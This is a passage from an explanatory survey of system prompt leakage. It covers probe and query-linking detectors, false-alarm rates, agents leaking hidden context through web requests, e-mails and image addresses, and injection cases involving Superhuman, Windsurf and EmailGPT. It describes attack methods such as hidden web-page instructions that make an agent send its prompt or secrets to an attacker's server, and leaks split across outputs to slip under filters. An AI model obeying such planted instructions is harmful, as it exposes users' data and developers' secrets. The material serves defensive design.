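| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

These results are encouraging because the probe performed almost as well on unfamiliar cases. A more complicated classifier was hardly better, and 128 training examples were enough for useful results. Signs of a leak were easy to detect from about a third of the way through the model's layers. The experiments show only that the hidden states predict leaks. Dong and colleagues describe this signal as the model's "intent" to leak, but it could exist without the model having decided anything.

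All the cases in this table were attacks, so the probe had to distinguish those that would succeed from those that would fail. For a more realistic test, Dong and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with seven attacks that use translation or encoding, and ran them on Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the probe with two checks on the finished answer. One measured word overlap using ROUGE-L, and the other had a language model judge whether the answer was a leak. The last column below is calculated from the other figures and the 3,850 cases without a leak.

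| Detector | Leaks caught | Alarms that were real leaks | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.4 | 66% | 92% | 1.4% |
| Word overlap of at least 0.8 | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 99.5% | 75% | 8.7% |
| Probe | 89% | 91% | 2.3% |

The judge caught almost every leak but raised the most false alarms. The probe gave the best overall balance and needed very little computation. Some of its false alarms may have been failed attacks, and blocking those would not harm ordinary customers.

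Like PromptKeeper, a probe can be used only by someone who controls the model. It also needs retraining for each new model, and a probe trained on one layer stopped working when applied to a lower layer of the same model. The main tests used handwritten attacks in single messages. Early results suggest that the probe also detects many optimised queries, but attackers who know about it might find queries that leak the prompt without triggering it.

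### Linking an attacker's queries

A developer who can't see inside the model can still examine the queries. Prompt injection detectors are a poor substitute for detectors designed to recognise extraction. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a leading injection detector, caught only 38.3 per cent of the LeakBench attacks. DataSentinel is designed to detect instructions that divert the model from its task, but an extraction query may be a polite request to read something out.

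AdvGuard, from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, looks for extraction both in single queries and across a session. A classifier scores each query from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above 0.8. If a query passes, AdvGuard converts it into a vector and finds the most similar earlier query in the session. It links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold derived from 10,000 harmless queries.

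An attacker who keeps rewording the same request gradually builds up a large group of linked queries. AdvGuard adds up the similarities w_ij of all the linked pairs in the group C:

s_C = Σ w_ij

A customer who asks three related questions creates two links. If each link has a similarity of 0.7, the total is 1.4. An attacker who sends 30 similar queries creates 29 links, which total 20.3 at the same similarity. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals.

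Someone editing a letter can also send many similar queries, so AdvGuard passes the selected groups to a neural network that considers how the queries connect as well as how similar they are. If the network classifies the queries as an attack, AdvGuard refuses every later query in the session. A false alarm at this stage is much more annoying than one blocked answer, because the customer has to start again.

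In tests that mixed attacks with harmless queries, AdvGuard caught between 91 and 100 per cent of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It caught at least 94 per cent of the queries from LeakAgent (formerly PrivAgent). LLM Guard caught only about 71 per cent, although it had detected nearly all of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks.

In a harder test, AdvGuard stood between the target model and two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, which could adjust their queries after each refusal. The table shows the range, across four open models, of how often the extracted text contained the whole system prompt.

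| Defence | PLeak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74–97% | 85–98% |
| Sandwich defence | 48–91% | 37–95% |
| Output filter | 9–29% | 9–33% |
| PromptObfuscation | 1–2% | 1–14% |
| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| AdvGuard | 1–2% | 1–9% |

AdvGuard was about as effective as PromptKeeper against PLeak and slightly less effective against LeakAgent, but it is far easier to deploy because it needs only the queries. Its worst result was against LeakAgent on Qwen-2.5, where the extracted text also had a ROUGE-L score of 0.52, compared with 0.34 for PromptKeeper. The comparison doesn't include the usefulness of the answers, which was PromptKeeper's main weakness on LeakBench.

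AdvGuard has no access to the system prompt, so its refusals can't directly confirm an attacker's guess about the text, but it also can't detect whether an answer has leaked anything. It therefore has to stop the attack before a query succeeds.

This is a serious limitation against short attacks, because AdvGuard doesn't analyse a group until it contains 30 queries, and until then detection depends entirely on the classifier. In one set of tests, the classifier alone caught at least 95 per cent of attacks, but in another it caught only 69 per cent. At the lower rate, an attacker who tried ten different queries would have a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one past it, assuming independent chances. The repetition template that Peng and colleagues tested recovered the prompt in a single query about 70 per cent of the time, so one query that gets past the classifier may be enough.

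### Five hundred harmless answers for one leak

At these error rates, false alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms in ordinary use than in tests, because attacks are rarer. Most people who use a real booking assistant, for example, just want train tickets. By contrast, more than a fifth of the cases in the probe's comparison with other detectors were leaks, and a tenth of the queries in AdvGuard's mixed tests were attacks.

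Suppose again that one answer in 10,000 is a leak, but that the detector flags 5 per cent of harmless answers. Of 10,000 answers, 9,999 are harmless, and the detector blocks about 500 of them. Even if it always catches the leak, it blocks about 500 harmless answers for each one it stops, so 99.8 per cent of its alarms are false. A service with a million answers a day would stop 100 leaks and block about 50,000 harmless answers. (This 5 per cent is the share of harmless answers flagged, unlike PromptKeeper's α, which is the share of leaks missed.)

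The probe has the same problem. In the test, 91 per cent of its alarms were real leaks. If it still flagged 2.3 per cent of safe cases when only one case in 10,000 was a leak, it would raise about 260 false alarms for each leak it caught.

A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking an answer only when two detectors both flag it. If one flags 5 per cent of harmless answers, the other flags 2.3 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only about 0.1 per cent. That still means about 12 false alarms for every leak. In practice, the mistakes are likely to overlap, since a harmless answer about the refund rule could easily trigger both detectors. The combination also misses any leak that either detector misses.

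It may work better to apply the strict check only after a user has behaved suspiciously, for example by sending a query that the classifier scored just below its blocking threshold. If one in ten answers in such sessions is a leak, a detector that flags 5 per cent of harmless answers raises about one false alarm for every two leaks. Most customers would never encounter the strict check, but it would miss an attacker whose first query looked harmless and extracted the prompt.

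## What changes when the model is an agent

Most of the detectors described so far check either the user's messages or the reply the user sees. An agent can also send the system prompt to someone else in output the user never sees, such as web requests, e-mails and messages to other agents. A filter on the chat reply misses these. Agents also have more hidden context to leak. But in the two public cases that Yang and colleagues cite as serious attacks following a leak, the attacker didn't need the prompt to do harm.

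### Tool descriptions, permissions and retrieved policies

Suppose the railway turns Ada into a travel agent that can open web pages, look up bookings, send e-mails, save notes for later sessions and ask a second agent to approve refunds. The 20-word prompt is now a small part of the model's input. The rest consists of descriptions of each tool and its parameters, rules about which actions need approval, and any internal policy the application has retrieved for the current request.

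Some agents' prompts also contain secret tokens for detecting prompt injection, according to *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. Someone who extracts such a prompt learns what the agent can do and what its defences look for.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks on 3 August, in which "System Prompt Leakage" became "Hidden Context Exposure". *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas (formal descriptions of tools and their parameters) and policy information under the new category. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, adds user roles, permissions and workflows.

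The definition has also widened to include inferring or reconstructing the hidden context, as Eric (2026) explains in *Hidden Context Exposure*, a Chinese-language blog post. If a customer works out the railway's refund limit from the assistant's replies, that could therefore count as exposure, even though no text has leaked for a fingerprint to match. OWASP already warned of this in its 2025 entry, but the entry's title referred only to the prompt.

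Meiri, who works for the internet security company Akamai, thinks the category has become more prominent, though it dropped from seventh to eighth in the ranking. His team studied more than 170 assistants and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information yet still reveal its tools and limits when asked harmless-looking questions. He doesn't say how often this happened, and Akamai is about to sell a detector for such questions.

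Eric also ran a small experiment to see whether the position of the hidden text matters. He invented a policy containing a distinctive code and three facts, put it in one of four places in the input of Gemma 4, an open model, and made five requests for it in each position. An answer counted as a reconstruction if it got at least two of the three facts right.

| Position of the policy | Exact code in the answer | Policy reconstructed |
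|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Block marked as developer instructions | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Retrieved note | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tool description | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The policy leaked in 19 of the 20 answers, but a search for the exact code found only ten of these leaks. In the other nine, the model had put a backslash before each underscore in the code, as some formatting systems require. A filter that removed punctuation before matching would have caught these too. The model disclosed nothing in 20 further runs that asked only for a harmless summary. With one model and five attempts per position, the experiment can't show whether any position is safer than another, but it gives no reason to think that text in a tool description is safe from extraction.

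### One request and seven outputs

A customer tells the travel agent that his train has been cancelled and asks for his 80 pounds back. He also asks it to look up his hotel's rules on late arrival and tell the hotel he will be late. The agent might take the following steps, each of which produces an output that could contain part of the system prompt.

| Step | Who receives the output | Where the fingerprint check has to run |
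|---|---|---|
| Opens the hotel's web page | The hotel's web server | On the decoded web address, before the request |
| Looks up the booking | The booking system | On the search terms, before the lookup |
| Asks for approval of the refund | The approvals agent | On the message, before delivery |
| E-mails the hotel | The hotel's staff | On the subject, text and attachments, before sending |
| Saves a note about the customer | The agent itself, in later sessions | On the note, before saving |
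| Replies to the customer | The customer and the browser | On the full reply, including link and image addresses, before display |
| Application records the session | Railway staff, perhaps a monitoring company | On the record, before it leaves the railway's systems |

A filter on the chat reply covers only the sixth step. In the Nevan study, three models first disclosed the planted code when asked to save their instructions to a file, so an agent that can write files also needs a check on what it writes to them.

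The checks have to run before the agent acts, because an application can try to remove a leaked prompt from a user's screen but can't take back an e-mail or a web request. Computing time shouldn't be a problem, because seven checks would take about 20 milliseconds at ZeroLeaks' published speed, while the agent as a whole may take several seconds.

An agent can leak its system prompt by opening a web page, because the address can carry text to whoever runs the server. An address can't contain spaces, so software replaces each one with a code, usually "%20". The filter has to decode the address before scoring it. If it only removes punctuation, "never offer refunds" becomes the single word "never20offer20refunds", and even a complete copy of the prompt scores zero.

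Images in the chat reply cause a similar problem. The browser requests an image as soon as it displays the reply, and the image's address can contain stolen text. A filter that checks only the visible words would miss that text.

The session record often includes the model's entire input, in which case a fingerprint check would find the system prompt every time. It is simpler to remove the prompt from the record before sending it to an outside company, and to limit who can read the original.

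The filter should also add up matches from all steps. An attacker could have the agent put the first ten words of the railway's prompt in a web address and the other ten in an e-mail. Each output would contain six of the 16 five-word n-grams, or 38 per cent, and fall below a threshold of 40 per cent, but together they would contain 12, or 75 per cent.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check flags one harmless output in 1,000 and the checks err independently, about seven in 1,000 requests like this customer's will trigger at least one false alarm. A false alarm can also stop the agent halfway through a task, for example after it has told the hotel about the late arrival but before it has replied to the customer.

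### When a tool call has to carry the instructions

The approvals agent needs the reason for each request. Suppose the refund rule is internal and the travel agent copies it verbatim into its message to the approvals agent. The message contains seven of the prompt's 16 n-grams, so it scores 44 per cent. A filter with a threshold of 40 per cent would block it, so no customer could get a refund of more than 50 pounds.

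The developer could switch off the check for messages to the approvals agent, but then the whole prompt could pass through. The approvals agent might also quote the rule in a reply to somebody else. The developer therefore needs to check the outputs of the approvals agent, and of any other agent that receives the text, against the travel agent's fingerprint as well as each agent's own.

A narrower exception is safer. The filter can ignore the seven n-grams in the refund rule, but only in messages to the approvals agent. It would still check the other nine, all of which would match if the travel agent sent its entire prompt. It would also block the refund rule in an e-mail to the hotel.

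Better still, the developer can design the tool so that it doesn't need any text from the prompt. The travel agent could send a booking number, the amount of 80 pounds and the number of the relevant rule, and the approvals system could look up the rule's wording. The application could then reject anything in those fields that isn't a number. An attacker might still smuggle out a few digits in the amount field, but not a sentence. Many tools do need free text, though, including the one that sends e-mails.

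The other parts of the hidden context are harder to fingerprint than the system prompt. Every tool call contains the tool's name and parameters, so registering these would flag every call. The developer can instead register the sentences that describe the tool. Retrieved policies change from one request to the next, so the application has to compute their fingerprints as it adds them to the input. It also has to distinguish documents the agent may quote from those it may not, since one search could return both the public timetable and an internal rule on compensation.

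### When the attacker is not the user

An agent that reads web pages, e-mails and files can receive instructions from whoever wrote them. Suppose a customer asks an agent about late arrival at a hotel, and the hotel's page contains hidden text telling the agent to add its system prompt to the next web address it opens. The prompt may go to the attacker's server while the customer gets a normal reply. The customer has no part in the attack and no way of noticing the leak.

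This undermines several defences described earlier. AdvGuard looks for suspicious queries from the user, but the customer's only query is about a train and a hotel. A limit on queries per account doesn't restrict the attacker, because every customer who visits the page uses their own allowance. A canary token for each session still proves that a leak occurred, but it traces the leak to the customer's account, so blocking that account would punish the victim.

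Planting instructions is a roundabout way to get the system prompt of a product that is open to the public, because the attacker could open an account and ask for the prompt directly. It makes more sense when only a company's employees can use the agent, or when the attacker wants the parts of the hidden context that belong to a particular user, such as permissions and retrieved documents.

In many known cases, the attacker was not trying to extract the system prompt. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Superhuman AI, an e-mail assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information, to the attacker's Google Form. A fingerprint of the assistant's system prompt would not have matched any of the stolen data. The application loaded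 images only from permitted sites, but these included a Google domain that also hosts forms, which can store data sent in a web address. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

### The Windsurf vulnerability

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent called Cascade. *Hijacking Windsurf*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how the researcher first read Cascade's system prompt to look for tools that an attacker could misuse. One tool could read web pages without asking the user for approval.

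The researcher then put instructions in a source code file. When a developer asked Cascade to analyse that file, Cascade read another file containing the developer's secret settings and sent the contents to an outside server in a web request. A second version of the attack sent the secrets in the address of an image. The researcher reported both problems to Windsurf on 30 May 2025. Windsurf acknowledged the report but did not answer further questions about a fix. After three months, Embrace The Red published the findings without the text of the attacks.

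Others reported much the same weakness. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a test in which instructions in a project's introductory file made the agent find a secret and send it out, even with automatic execution switched off. Tenable's *TRA-2025-47* (2025) records that Windsurf was still considering a solution on 5 September. Tenable suggested that the web-reading tool should require the user's approval.

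The prompt was less important in the original account than Yang and colleagues make it sound. They describe the case as one in which attackers could exploit leaked prompt logic to misuse a tool. The researcher did learn from the prompt which tool to try, which probably saved some time. But any user could have asked Cascade to open a web page and noticed that it did so without asking permission. Cascade also had the tool's description in its input, so the planted instructions may not have had to name the tool.

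Neither keeping the prompt secret nor adding a fingerprint filter would have fixed the vulnerability, because the stolen text came from the developer's files. Embrace The Red recommends asking for approval before the agent contacts an untrusted server, keeping a list of trusted sites, and displaying images only from those sites. These measures limit what the agent can do after an attacker has taken control of it, and would also make it harder to send out the system prompt.

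Lists of permitted domains need careful design, as the permitted Google domain in the Superhuman case shows. Willison has also reported that Ayush Paul found a hole in the web-reading tool of Anthropic's Claude. The tool's protections against this kind of theft had previously impressed Willison.

Windsurf's memory made the problem worse. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* explains that planted instructions could make Cascade save a memory without the user's approval. The instructions would then remain active in later sessions and could keep making Cascade send out data. A fingerprint check on saved memories would find copies of the system prompt, but not new instructions written by an attacker.

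### The EmailGPT vulnerability

EmailGPT is a browser extension and online service that uses OpenAI's models to help people write e-mails in Gmail. MITRE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, states that anyone with access to the service could inject a prompt and take over the service's logic. The attacker could then make it leak its fixed system prompts "and/or execute unwanted prompts". The attacker here was the user, and the record doesn't mention planted documents or tools.

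Yang and colleagues write that the flaw could expose the system prompt and bypass "execution controls", leading to unintended disclosure of data. The official record, which is vaguer, lists leaking the system prompt and running unwanted prompts as two possible results of the same weakness. It doesn't indicate that an attacker had to leak the system prompt before running unwanted ones.

Alshehri (2024), who discovered the flaw, lists the possible damage in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* as loss of intellectual property, denial of service and direct financial loss. Repeated requests would cause the financial loss, because EmailGPT's developers paid OpenAI for each one. An attacker could run up that bill without seeing the system prompt.

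The catalogue entry rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10 (medium) under one version of the standard scale and 8.5 (high) under a newer one. The newer score also assumes serious effects on other connected systems, though the description doesn't name any. On 6 June 2024, the day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. EmailGPT's developers hadn't responded to three attempts to contact them, and Alshehri's advisory recommended removing the application from networks immediately.

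The system prompts were fixed, so the developers could have registered them once and used a fingerprint filter to block exact copies. The filter would not have stopped people from using the service to run their own prompts at the developers' expense.

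## Whether a system prompt should be secret at all

People disagree about whether developers should try to hide their system prompts. Many developers regard the prompt as their property and think it could show attackers how their application is defended. OWASP advises them not to treat it as a secret or rely on it for security. Advocates of openness want companies to publish it so that users know what rules a chatbot follows. On security, the evidence supports OWASP's advice, because a well-designed application loses little when its prompt leaks, and secrecy would not have fixed the vulnerabilities in Windsurf or EmailGPT. Secrecy has some commercial value, but a competitor can imitate an application from its ordinary answers without seeing the prompt.

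### What each side assumes

The property argument assumes that a good prompt takes skill to write and that anyone who has the text can use it immediately. In *Uncovering Prompt Elements*, Qian, Peng and colleagues point out that PromptBase alone has more than 350,000 users. They also mention Grimoire, a custom GPT that others copied in full after its prompt leaked, and a trade-secret lawsuit involving OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool.

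The security argument depends on the assumption that people can get around an application's rules more easily if they know them. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) accept this as a legitimate reason for secrecy, although they want companies to be more open.

OWASP agrees that a leaked prompt can help an attacker, but sees the leak as a symptom of poor design. If a stranger gets into a database using a password from the prompt, the developer's mistake was putting it there. Similarly, if a customer reads a bank's loan limit in the prompt and then borrows more, the developer was wrong to rely on a language model to enforce the limit.

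The case for publishing system prompts is that they influence what users read. Johnson, who runs the best-known collection of leaked prompts, told the Washington Post that a model is sometimes not really honest with you because someone has instructed it to behave that way, according to in.gr. When the prompt is secret and a chatbot starts behaving differently, users can't tell whether the company has changed the model or just a line of the prompt. In July 2025, xAI attributed racist and antisemitic answers from Grok to the chatbot's system prompt. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI added and removed instructions about politically incorrect claims and independence from Elon Musk's views within a week.

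They also surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. The sample is small, and participants did not have to give anything up for transparency, so the survey is better evidence that people dislike hidden rules than that they would accept a less secure product to see them.

### Which companies publish their prompts

Most companies that develop large models keep their system prompts confidential, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026). In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, apparently not counting xAI. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, still credits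 Anthropic with leading the industry in this kind of transparency.

Even Anthropic publishes only part of what its models receive. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company releases one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions used in other chats. The published text also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, though Willison obtained these in April 2026 by asking Claude for an exact copy.

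Publishing system prompts lets outsiders see how the rules change. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt has a long section on refusing to reproduce song lyrics, which Anthropic added within days of news that two music publishers were suing it. The instructions for ending a conversation with an abusive user are gone. But Fable 5.1 could still describe such rules in detail, and according to its replies, they are in a separate block of text that the application adds when the feature is switched on. Anyone who read only the published prompt would have thought that Anthropic had dropped the rules.

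xAI put its prompts on GitHub after two incidents in which somebody changed them without authorisation. A statement quoted by Willison explains that the company doesn't protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. But when xAI explained the antisemitic answers, it blamed an instruction that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison could not find this sentence anywhere in the history of the published prompts, and suggested that xAI should update them automatically. xAI still lists the collection as public in 2026, but users have no simple way to check that it matches the prompts in use.

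Leaks can provide that check. *AISPA* (2026), which audits system prompts from the user's point of view, took all its prompts from public collections of leaked or community-disclosed texts. It compared copies of the same product's prompt from several collections and found that they largely agreed. This suggests the copies are accurate if different people extracted them independently, but collections can also copy from one another. A defence that prevents extraction also makes such audits harder.

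A company can let a regulator examine its system prompt without revealing it to competitors. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and the report includes the system prompt.

### What developers had to lose

The prompts that Yang and colleagues obtained from 1,064 applications show how often each side's worries are justified. For each kind of content, the last column of the table below gives a remedy that doesn't depend on keeping the prompt secret.

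| Content | Share of leaking applications | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic | 100% | Hardly any, since the model needs it |
| Workflow details, such as tool parameters | 5.1% | Limit what each tool can do |
| Material from private documents | 4.7% | Retrieve only what the user may see |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% | Delete them |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | Store them on the server |
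| Platform's own defence rules | 0.8% | Run those checks outside the model |

The five smaller groups add up to about 15 per cent of the applications, or less if some applications belong to more than one group. So at least 85 per cent leaked only their functional logic, though that logic may include rules useful to an attacker, such as the railway's refund limit.

The more dangerous leaks were rarer and easier to prevent. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that users could obtain their prompts. Some then removed personal information or cancelled the credentials they had exposed, as the developer of the popular travel planner did with the key for the mapping service. These repairs protect the developers even if the prompts continue to leak.

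### How the platforms responded

Yang and colleagues also reported the leaks to the six platforms, which all acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave the researchers some recognition through their bug bounty schemes, which reward people who report security flaws. The other four didn't rate the severity.

Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's public policy as an example of these other responses. It excludes model safety issues from the company's bug bounty on the grounds that they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. This description fits prompt extraction, since blocking one query leaves many others that work. But the policy covers safety issues in general, so it doesn't show how serious OpenAI considers a leaked prompt.

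The medium ratings don't settle the question either, because the reports included both prompts with exposed credentials and prompts with only instructions, and a platform might take only the exposed credentials seriously. When the study came out, Yang and colleagues were still waiting to hear whether the platforms had fixed anything.

### Cloning an application from its answers

An attacker who wants to copy a product doesn't necessarily need its prompt. *PRSA* inferred a working substitute from example inputs and outputs, and Qian and colleagues also chose the questions themselves. They wanted a new prompt that makes a model answer roughly as the original application does, even if the prompt's wording is completely different.

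They started with 170 public system prompts and identified elements that many share, such as the assistant's role, tone, goal, working steps and constraints. For each element, they wrote harmless questions that encourage the assistant to reveal it. When they told a baking assistant that it was a joy to talk to and asked how its developer had achieved this, its answer included humour, encouragement and a warm, cosy tone.

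A program then splits the answers into sentences, groups those with similar meanings and keeps the longest sentence from each group. These sentences form the cloned prompt. Finally, a language model compares the clone's answers with the original application's and suggests changes, and the program keeps a change only if it makes the answers more similar.

Qian and colleagues tested the clones on 282 questions for which the original prompt made a noticeable difference. They generated three answers per question with each prompt and measured how similar in meaning these were to the original application's answers, with a maximum score of 1.

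| Prompt given to the model | Median similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.756 |
| Cloned prompt | 0.743 | 0.818 |
| Cloned prompt after feedback | 0.762 | 0.849 |

The paper's abstract describes this as up to 85 per cent similarity. That figure is the average of the best matches, and a model with no system prompt reached 76 per cent by the same measure. The cloned prompts clearly helped, but much of the similarity comes from using the same model to answer the same question. However, answers vary between attempts even with an identical prompt, so a perfect clone would also score below 100 per cent, and the scores may understate how close the clones are to the originals.

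The average doesn't show whether a clone includes any particular rule. A competitor might produce an assistant that sounds like Ada but has no refund limit, because none of the questions were about refunds. The method also fails when several agents work on a request and the user sees only the final result. It can't reproduce a search engine or a program that the application depends on. Qian and colleagues surveyed 1,014 GitHub projects and found that about a third used a single fixed prompt, the type their method is designed to copy.

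Strict secrecy instructions, which every test included, did not prevent cloning. An output filter can't solve the problem either, because the attacker learns from answers that the developer wants customers to receive. PromptKeeper made reconstruction from these answers slightly harder, but only by generating some of them without the real prompt. Qian and colleagues suggest making answers more random, which would also make the product less consistent.

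### Recognising a prompt from conversation

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tried to determine whether two conversations came from agents with the same system prompt. They call this fingerprinting too, but their method compares the agents' behaviour without access to the text of either prompt.

They had a small model hold ordinary conversations with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts. They then trained a classifier to read the agents' side of two conversations and estimate whether the same agent had written both. In the main test, the prompts were absent from the classifier's training data, and the agents in each pair ran on the same model, so only their prompts could differ.

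With one conversation from each agent, the classifier's AUROC was 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It identified about 37 per cent of matching pairs and wrongly linked about 10 per cent of the others. With 50 conversations from each agent, the AUROC rose to 0.94, and the classifier identified 76 per cent of matching pairs and wrongly linked 7 per cent of the others.

It also worked on the public chatbots of five real airlines. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 even after White and colleagues removed the airlines' names, changed the destinations and left out the first message. This is weaker evidence about prompts, because the chatbots may also have run on different models or used different documents.

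Rewriting every reply with another model offered little protection. It lowered the AUROC by about 0.10, but the classifier still reached 0.94 with ten pairs of conversations.

Recognising a prompt reveals much less than extracting it, since the observer learns only that two agents probably have the same instructions. It could still help an attacker notice when a developer has changed the prompt. The developer could use the same method to investigate a competitor whose assistant seems suspiciously similar to its own, although a match would only justify further questions, not prove copying.

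### Designs that make a leak less costly

OWASP's first recommendation is to keep sensitive data out of the prompt. Suppose Ada needs a key to use the railway's booking system. The model should output only a request to look up a booking number. The application's server receives the request, adds the key, contacts the booking system and returns the result to the model. As long as the booking system doesn't include the key in its replies, the key never enters the model's input, so no query can make the model repeat it.

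Permissions belong in ordinary code as well. When Ada requests a refund of 80 pounds, the payment program should check its own records for a supervisor's approval and reject the request if there is none. Then it doesn't matter whether the customer has read the rule or persuaded Ada to ignore it. The program should also take the customer's identity from the login, or an attacker could have Ada look up somebody else's booking.

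Knowing a rule can still help someone find a gap in it. A customer who has read the refund limit might split a claim for 80 pounds into two claims for 40. The program could prevent this by adding up all the refunds for each booking. That would be better than hiding the limit, which customers can discover by trial and error.

If an agent's tasks require different levels of access, OWASP recommends dividing the tasks among several agents, each with only the privileges it needs. The railway could have one agent read hotel websites and another handle refunds. A malicious web page might then take over the first agent and extract its prompt, but that agent would have no tool for paying out money. The refund program would still have to check every request, because the attacker could have the first agent send the second a refund request.

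OWASP also recommends an independent system that inspects the model's output. An output filter is such a system, so using one is compatible with OWASP's advice as long as nothing important depends on the filter.

OWASP suggests avoiding system prompts for controlling behaviour where possible, but this is hard to do because code can't easily make an assistant polite or decide how much sympathy a complaint deserves. Most applications will still need a prompt with rules like these, and some of those prompts will leak.

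### What secrecy is still worth

A prompt can be useful without being secret. Anthropic publishes a version of the Claude website's system prompt. In 2026 it reported that the safety instructions in the website's prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model used through the API without a system prompt. The comparison doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked better if they were secret.

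When Anthropic first published its prompts in 2024, some people in the industry warned that attackers could study them for weaknesses. Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University and the software company Pegasystems, told ITPro that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks (*Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*).

Publishing a system prompt hurts some companies more than others. Anthropic and xAI own the models behind their chatbots, so a competitor who copies a published prompt gets only a small part of the product. A developer who rents a model may have little to sell apart from the prompt. Nick Dobos created Grimoire and saw others copy it, but he still welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish. His support is consistent with the risk to small developers if the case for openness is strongest for companies whose prompts affect millions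 of people and whose business doesn't depend on hiding them.

Secrecy can give a small developer a head start, because competitors can use an extracted prompt immediately, while cloning the product without it takes work and gives an imperfect result. A developer who publishes a prompt also gives up trade-secret protection, which generally covers only information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep confidential.

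Some rules, such as those for flagging possible fraud in refund claims, also work less well once people know them. The railway should run those checks in a separate program, where nobody can extract them by talking to Ada.

A developer can decide how much protection a prompt needs by imagining that it will appear in Johnson's collection tomorrow. If the railway would have to cancel a key or rush to close a gap in its refund process, it should do so now, whether or not the prompt ever leaks. If the only harm would be that another company's assistant might soon sound like Ada, a secrecy instruction and a simple filter are probably enough.
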